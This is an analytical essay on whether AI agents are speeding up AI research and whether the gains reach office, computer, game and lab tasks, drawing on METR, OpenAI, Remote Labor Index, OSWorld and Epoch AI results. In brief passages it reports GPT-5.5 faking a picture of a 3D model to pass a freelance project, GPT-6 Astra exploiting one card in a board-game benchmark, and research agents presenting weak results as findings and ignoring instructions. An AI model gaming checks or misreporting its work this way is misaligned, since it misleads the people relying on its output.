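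Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the success rate in either direction. Suppose the classifier can settle 60 of every 100 tasks, and 28 of those succeeded. The published rate would be about 47%, but the true rate would be 28% if all 40 unsettled tasks failed and 68% if they all succeeded. Real errors are surely smaller, but a researcher who drops a task halfway may leave no clear outcome, and such tasks are probably failures more often than not.

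The November figures are also stricter than they look, because they count only work that agents finished without human help. In the six months before the September report, a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. In January, most of the agents' output went to research and infrastructure code. By August, output had grown for every kind of work, notably technical help and monitoring, the two tasks at the top of the table. Such a shift raises the average success rate even if the agents don't improve. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and monitoring grows from a fifth of these tasks to three-fifths, the average rises from 36% to 57%.

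The mix of tasks could also have shifted toward harder ones. Each researcher's agents ran for 11 times as long in October as in May, so researchers must have been handing over work they used to do themselves, and some of it was presumably harder. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this problem, but a vague three-hour task and a precise one still fall into the same group. The rise from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but weaker evidence of how much the agents' abilities grew.

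High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. An average over delegated tasks excludes work that people don't delegate.

OpenAI's interviews with its researchers cover some of that missing work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

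Those few recollections suggest that AI began to contribute ideas well after it began to write most of the code, though it is hard to tell in hindsight who had an idea in a long conversation. Some researchers also complained that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, extends this comparison to public models using longer and more open-ended tasks. It still measures tasks by the time a person needs, but for the longest ones that time comes more from estimates than from timed attempts. Open-ended tasks also require someone to decide how good a result must be to count as a success, and a stricter judge would give the same model a shorter time horizon.

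In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar" and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", which is hard to reconcile with the first result.

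Both can be true if a competent design passes the bar but only one that METR would want to run counts as useful. Newsroom America doesn't report where METR set the bar, so this is only the most likely reading, and "borderline useful" would be too generous a summary. On either reading, judgement has improved within a year but remains well behind the best models' coding.

Scoring philosophical arguments, where models fell short of people, is relevant here because nothing external settles the answer. METR (2026) had used a similar pair in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release on five tasks over ten working days. One was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which can be scored by time. Another used conceptual arguments that people had rated. If training methods determine which abilities improve first, Opus 5.5 should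 do better on the speedrun.

Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Two verbal grades a year apart can't show whether judgement is improving faster or slower than coding.

### What agents add when the score is clear

Research with a clear score can still be hard. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to compare agents with people by cost. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. Interviews with two of the main contributors and estimates by an AI model suggested that people spend about 16 hours on each further 1% of speed, much of it on ideas that fail. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

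METR then gave six AI models the contest's 78th record and let each spend up to $10,000. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person only on smaller budgets.

The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought around 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but that many weren't very original.

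The agents started from training that people had already made 33 times faster, so further gains were hard to find. That speed-up equals about 350 successive 1% improvements, or some 5,600 hours of work at METR's rate. On Anthropic's training-code task, which starts from unoptimised code, agents reached a 52-fold speed-up. Both tests measure the same skill, but agents look far better than people at machine-learning engineering on Anthropic's task and barely competitive on the other.

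### Two papers that the authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole research questions. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. Each agent received one paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of credit for running the AI model, further credit for experiments and full web access. It had to write a paper worthy of a top conference, which the original authors then reviewed as they would any submission.

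The questions were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. The authors rejected both of the agents' papers outright, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Originality scored best, with 3 out of 4 for the first paper. The agents had proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but they tested the ideas on small hand-made or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.

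The agents therefore had less trouble finding a sensible direction than judging how much evidence would settle the question. They also knew of faults in their work. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats. Both had abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours and did not fundamentally change their approach afterwards.

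They also managed the project badly. Both runs ended with hours left and less than half of the model budget spent, although the agents could see their own usage. They ignored instructions on exploration time and paper length, so neither paper met the conference's formal requirements.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these biases but think the papers were too poor for that to matter, and they have released material from the study so that other experts can judge. The authors also had months to work, while the agents had six days. More time would probably not have saved the papers, though, because the agents didn't use all the time they had.

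Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for it. This is evidence against another possible objection, that OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, held the model back. Both models are now a generation or more old. The team plans to test newer ones, but until then the study shows only the level of research judgement in mid-2026, not how fast it is improving.

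Other teams have also had AI-written papers pass blind review. One of three manuscripts from the AI Scientist-v2 project scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance, twenty submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

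### Why benchmarks and real work differ in level

The agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed at things that METR's older tasks rarely test. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself listed how these tasks differ from ordinary work. They are scored automatically, few require the model to ration a scarce resource, and few punish mistakes. An agent that can't budget its time, or doesn't notice that a result is too weak to publish, therefore loses little on them.

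Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses company figures to compare benchmarks with real work. At Google, agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take humans about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure is 16 minutes, adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. Naam's ratios of benchmark to real-work horizons, 41 for Google and 33 for OpenAI, imply benchmark horizons of roughly six and nine hours.

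If METR's 80% horizons double every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimates, a 33-fold gap equals about 21 months of progress. Much of that gap could come from differences in how fast the people behind each figure work, since METR has estimated that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster than the people it timed. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a tenfold correction would leave a roughly threefold gap, or about seven months of progress. Naam correctly stresses that his gaps exceed this tenfold estimate, but the remainder is much smaller than 33-fold.

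Benchmarks can also understate what agents can do. Cotra, writing several months before Naam, notes that agents had built web browsers and a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run). These projects would take a person weeks or months, and the agents' results were imperfect but better than their measured time horizons suggested. All the projects were very well specified, with a great deal of public code to learn from. Her examples and Naam's figures in minutes can both be accurate if the clarity of a task matters more than its length.

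thezvi argues that public models hide the recent acceleration. This may be an adequate reply to critics who rely on public scores, but not to Naam, whose OpenAI figures come from researchers with access to the company's newest internal models.

### Whether real work is improving more slowly

Naam's more important claim is that the gap at 80% success is widening. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of this using METR's curve, where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope.

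If the task lengths are set to the geometric midpoints of OpenAI's two ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the March success rates of 23% and 13% give a slope of 1.0 and a 50% horizon of 51 minutes. The October rates of 46% and 35% give a slope of 0.66 and a horizon of 2.2 hours.

The curve became flatter because success rates improved more on long tasks than on short ones. The 80% horizon equals *h* divided by 4^(1/β), so the flattening offset part of the rise in *h*, and the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16.

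| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's tasks, 50% success | – | – | 3.6 months |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | – | – | 4.2 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| OpenAI's at 50%, if 15% of requests can't succeed | 65 minutes | 3.5 hours | 4 months |
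| OpenAI's at 80%, if 15% of requests can't succeed | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |

At 50% success, performance on real research tasks improved nearly as fast as on the benchmark. At 80% success it hardly improved, which agrees with Naam. The 80% result is fragile because it extrapolates a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes, and only two data points determine the curve's slope in each month.

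The last two rows test one cause of a flat curve. Some requests fail whatever their length, because the researcher asked for something impossible or a tool broke. If 15% of requests are like that (a hypothetical share), an 80% success rate overall requires the agent to succeed at 94% of the rest. Dividing each published success rate by 0.85 gives the rate on those remaining requests, and the doubling time at 80% falls from 19 months to seven. Naam makes a similar correction and finds that it changes his conclusions little.

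In all four rows, performance improves more slowly on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's, so Naam is probably right about the direction. The difference ranges from negligible to enormous, depending on the success rate and on the share of hopeless requests, which nobody has measured. If the tasks got easier over time, the true growth was even slower than measured, and if they got harder, it was faster.

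Agents can be useful even with a low success rate. An agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks saves an average of 83 minutes a task, less the time spent checking its work. OpenAI asked 101 research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. In a separate question about computing power, the median was 30%. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that a team with agents does at least as much as a team two-thirds larger without them. But the trade was hypothetical, and checking can be slow, since TechRadar reports that work that looks finished may contain errors that take people a long time to correct.

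## Whether the gains reach office, computer and physical tasks

If AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI, the self-improvement view predicts that the gains will later spread to work unrelated to building AI. Models would then start improving faster in domains that developers had not trained them for directly. AI helped Anthropic's research only a little until the end of 2025, so this faster improvement should begin with the models of mid-2026 at the earliest.

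A test can show whether the gains reach office, computer and physical tasks only if it has scores from well before and well after the change. Most tests of ordinary work date from 2025 or 2026, and few have scores for older models.

### Professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest tests of office work. Its tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 13.7% (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*). The best model has since reached about 74%.

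That is a large gain, but the record has no models from before GPT-4o, so it can't show whether the pace changed. The office work in GDPval is also a poor example of a domain that nobody trained for, since a developer that builds a test of such work presumably wants its models to do well on it.

A new model can improve at most kinds of office work and get worse at one. GPT-6 Astra beat OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on two office tests, by 69% to 60% on business workflows and by 31% to 27% on professional documents. But on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, Astra's Elo rating was about 45 points below Sol's, which means it should win about 44% of their head-to-head comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped too early.

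The Remote Labor Index has a more informative record because people compare the AI's work with work that clients paid for. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including animation, architecture, audio and data analysis, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's, and the majority decides.

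| System | Share of projects accepted | Projects out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus, the best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Scale AI gives no confidence intervals. If the projects were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 11% to 21% for Fable 5 and from 1% to 5% for Manus, so chance alone would not explain the rise. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only the 218 projects graded by then, and that the rate would have been 14.6% if all the others had failed.

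Opus 4.6 passed one more project than Opus 4.5, and Fable 5 passed 28 more than Opus 4.6, but some of this apparent acceleration may come from changes in the test conditions. At launch, each project had a budget of up to $30. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three newest models had $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. They also had over 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the money ran out. The paper found that the critic improved results. Without a run of Opus 4.6 under the new conditions, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from better models.

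Converting these scores to time horizons wouldn't help either, because success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Models fail at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some that take a person hours, such as coding. The time a job takes a person is therefore a poor common measure of difficulty across office work, and the test can't show how many months AI's abilities in freelance work trail its abilities in software.

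Newer tests show how well models perform now, but not how fast they are improving. On the 122 professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first at 45.9%, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. Only four tasks separate the first from the last of these. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored an average of 65% on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. In February, every attempt at one researcher's tasks had failed. Comparing the February result with the later one doesn't measure progress, because the tasks differ and a model can earn 65% of the marks on every task without finishing any of them to a professional standard.

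All these tasks are also more clearly defined than the work in a real job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI that improves on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to become more useful in practice, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

The broadest evidence suggests that AI performance is rising gradually across many tasks at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gathered over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They found little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. This fits better with the view that all abilities rise together than with the view that office work lags behind research skills. However, the study covered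 only tasks that a language model can attempt in text, and a continuous rise can still get steeper.

### Operating a computer

OSWorld tests whether a model can do small jobs on a desktop computer using the screen, mouse and keyboard. On the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026 and the best system 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. Scores this high leave little room for the benchmark to show a speed-up in late 2026, when proponents of the self-improvement view would expect one.

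*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is much harder than the original OSWorld. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original tasks. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires reading the policy, finding the right amounts in receipts and bank records, reacting to an email that arrives partway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint, while full completion requires the whole task to be right.

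| System | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Original test, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original test, June 2026 |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Reported by its developer, which helped to write the test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7% | OpenAI's own run, with simulated delays |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI's own run, with simulated delays |
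| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own run, with modified tasks and grading |

The figures for Sai and Fable 5.1 are from the tracking site Steel.dev, which warns that Anthropic's result isn't directly comparable with the official ones because of changes Anthropic made. OpenAI provides the only like-for-like comparison between newer models, which shows a gain of about 7 points in partial score from Sol to Astra. The OSWorld 2.0 record began in June 2026, so it can't yet show whether the rate of improvement has changed.

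The full-completion rate can jump even when the underlying skill rises steadily, as with METR's longer projects. A late jump would therefore be weak evidence of acceleration unless the partial score also began rising faster.

The results by task length allow a rough check on METR's 2025 estimate that the time horizon for computer use was two minutes and doubled every four months. On that trend, the horizon would have reached about 19 minutes by April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came out. These two models completed 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. If such a task typically took 30 minutes, and success rates fell with task length at METR's usual rate, the models' horizon would be only about seven minutes. The new tasks are probably harder for their length than the old ones, so this doesn't show a slowdown, but there is no sign of a speed-up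 by spring 2026.

Coding skill carries over to computer use, because an agent can do an office job by writing a script instead of using the mouse. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files. Better coding could therefore raise scores on office tasks at once, without any improvement in AI research. But weaknesses other than coding usually held the agents back. They lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

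### Learning from experience

If an AI could learn an unfamiliar job by practising, its gains would extend to almost any field. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this ability with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes up to 21 objectives. The model plays repeatedly, takes notes, and is told that only its last few games count.

At first the models learned almost nothing from practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that their scores stayed flat over 30 games in July, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Fatigue, the game's main penalty, uses up a player's cards. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue a round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. Newer models scored better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

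Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* defines a model's learning score as its best score in the last two games of a ten-game run, minus its best score in a run of only two games. In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra games in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two to three. The best models' average scores now exceed the median person's, based on 13 people who each had up to 60 paid hours to learn the game.

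The improvement is the best candidate so far for gains spreading to an untrained domain, since few customers would pay for skill at an obscure board game. But learning scores go back only to July 2026, which is too recent to establish an earlier rate of improvement for comparison. During those months, Epoch AI also changed the scoring, the prompt and the number of runs, and banned one card after GPT-6 Astra exploited it to get a perfect score on over half its attempts. Some of the gain may come from training on similar games, which Epoch AI thought in July could plausibly help.

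Models have improved at other games at the same time. Epoch AI found that models that could barely win the card game Slay the Spire a few months earlier now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra solved the levels it completed with fewer actions than people needed. This comparison is directly relevant to learning, because each action gives the player more experience of the puzzle. Game scores alone can't show whether the models have become better learners in general or companies have trained them on many games.

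### Robots and hands-on work

Robotics has the least evidence. In METR's 2025 comparison, Tesla's driving software improved more slowly than AI in any other domain. Epoch AI assessed robots on industrial, household and navigation tasks in February 2026, but a single assessment can't show how fast they are improving. Robotics would be a good test of whether gains from better AI research spread to physical work, because it differs so much from what AI labs do, although gains would also take longest to appear there, since robots need hardware and practice in the real world.

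The best experiment on hands-on work is a randomized trial, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with or without AI. The team was not connected with the Epoch AI study above. Of the novices with access to mid-2025 AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. Leading 2025 models did well on GPQA Diamond's science questions, but this skill did not clearly carry over to laboratory work.

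The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one. The percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the groups differed by one person. By my rough calculation, the AI group would have needed about 13 successes, two and a half times the other group's rate, for the difference to be significant on a standard test. The trial also measured how well novices could use advice, and a clumsy novice may fail even with perfect instructions. The models tested are now more than a year old, and a single trial can't show a trend. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to exist.

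### Whether faster research produces general ability

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the gains need not spread, and that automating AI research would not quickly produce a system that is good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In Reed's account, a closed loop of AI researchers would raise scores on its tests without producing the wider abilities that the tests stand for.

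The argument starts from the claim that models get good at what they practise. Coding is unusual because the internet contains the code itself, whereas for most jobs it contains only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. AI companies therefore lack the data for most kinds of work, and can get it only by putting models to work in the economy.

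Cunningham and colleagues think better research could find methods that learn from far fewer examples, as people do, but Reed argues that a tenfold gain in learning from data does not help where there is no data. He also doubts that an isolated laboratory could recognise a better learning method without varied real problems to try it on.

The reply is stronger for current office work than for Reed's examples, which include curing Alzheimer's disease and running a large company. Models have improved at freelance animation and 3D design, which are not mainly text, so they evidently had something to learn from. The gains on Earthborne Rangers also suggest that models can pick up some skills within a task. But Anthropic and OpenAI already have many customers, so their models are not isolated in the way Reed describes. Present gains are therefore compatible with his argument, which would be tested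 only if research sped up much faster than the flow of data from customers.

Another reply is that AI can build the training environments. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that makes them, as saying that each one takes an engineer about a week and fixes one observed weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that each occupation needs 50 environments. Covering the 44 occupations in GDPval would then take one engineer 2,200 weeks, or about 46 working years. If an AI agent could build one environment in a day, 100 agents would finish in 22 days. Gains could then reach every occupation even if training on one didn't improve performance in the others.

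This works only if the environments mark the work correctly, and the Remote Labor Index provides a warning. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. On two newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | Judge's acceptances that people would reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | At least 65% |
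| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | At least 56% |

The last column assumes that the judge accepted everything people accepted, so the true shares may be higher but not lower. A model trained against this judge would earn more of its rewards from unacceptable work than from good work. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and detecting this required opening the 3D model. Judging office work takes the same computer skills that agents lack, so the judge tends to fail on the same work as the agents.

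The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and reinforcement learning needs a judge only to tell better attempts from worse ones. But the Center for AI Safety did not report whether the judge could rank two attempts at the same project, which is harder than ranking whole models. Reed's argument is therefore convincing for work whose quality only an expert or a customer can judge. It is much weaker for office tasks with a definite right answer, such as reconciling two sets of accounts, because AI-built environments should work about as well for these as they do for code.

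### Why later spending would look the same

Developers could also spread gains beyond coding by changing what they pay for. If a company starts with coding because it sells and is easy to check, further gains there will eventually cost more, and the company will get more from spending on spreadsheets, design or customer service. Progress in those domains would then speed up a model generation or two after coding, in the order and at about the time that the self-improvement view predicts, even if AI had contributed nothing to research.

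Purchases of training environments for particular industries suggest that companies are already training models for other domains. Reed expects companies to take over one line of business after another and gather data from each. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as the best model for computer use and professional work as well as for software and science, so companies will probably train models for all but a few commercially valuable domains.

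If spending drives the gains, they should appear first in the most lucrative work and be larger at the companies that paid for them. A better learning method should also help with tasks nobody would pay for. An obscure board game is therefore a better test than GDPval of whether the learning method has improved, but only until companies start to train on it.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart if AI builds the environments, because that would make environments cheaper and lead a company to buy more of them. Telling them apart would require knowing how much human work each environment took and how many the company would have bought at the old price.
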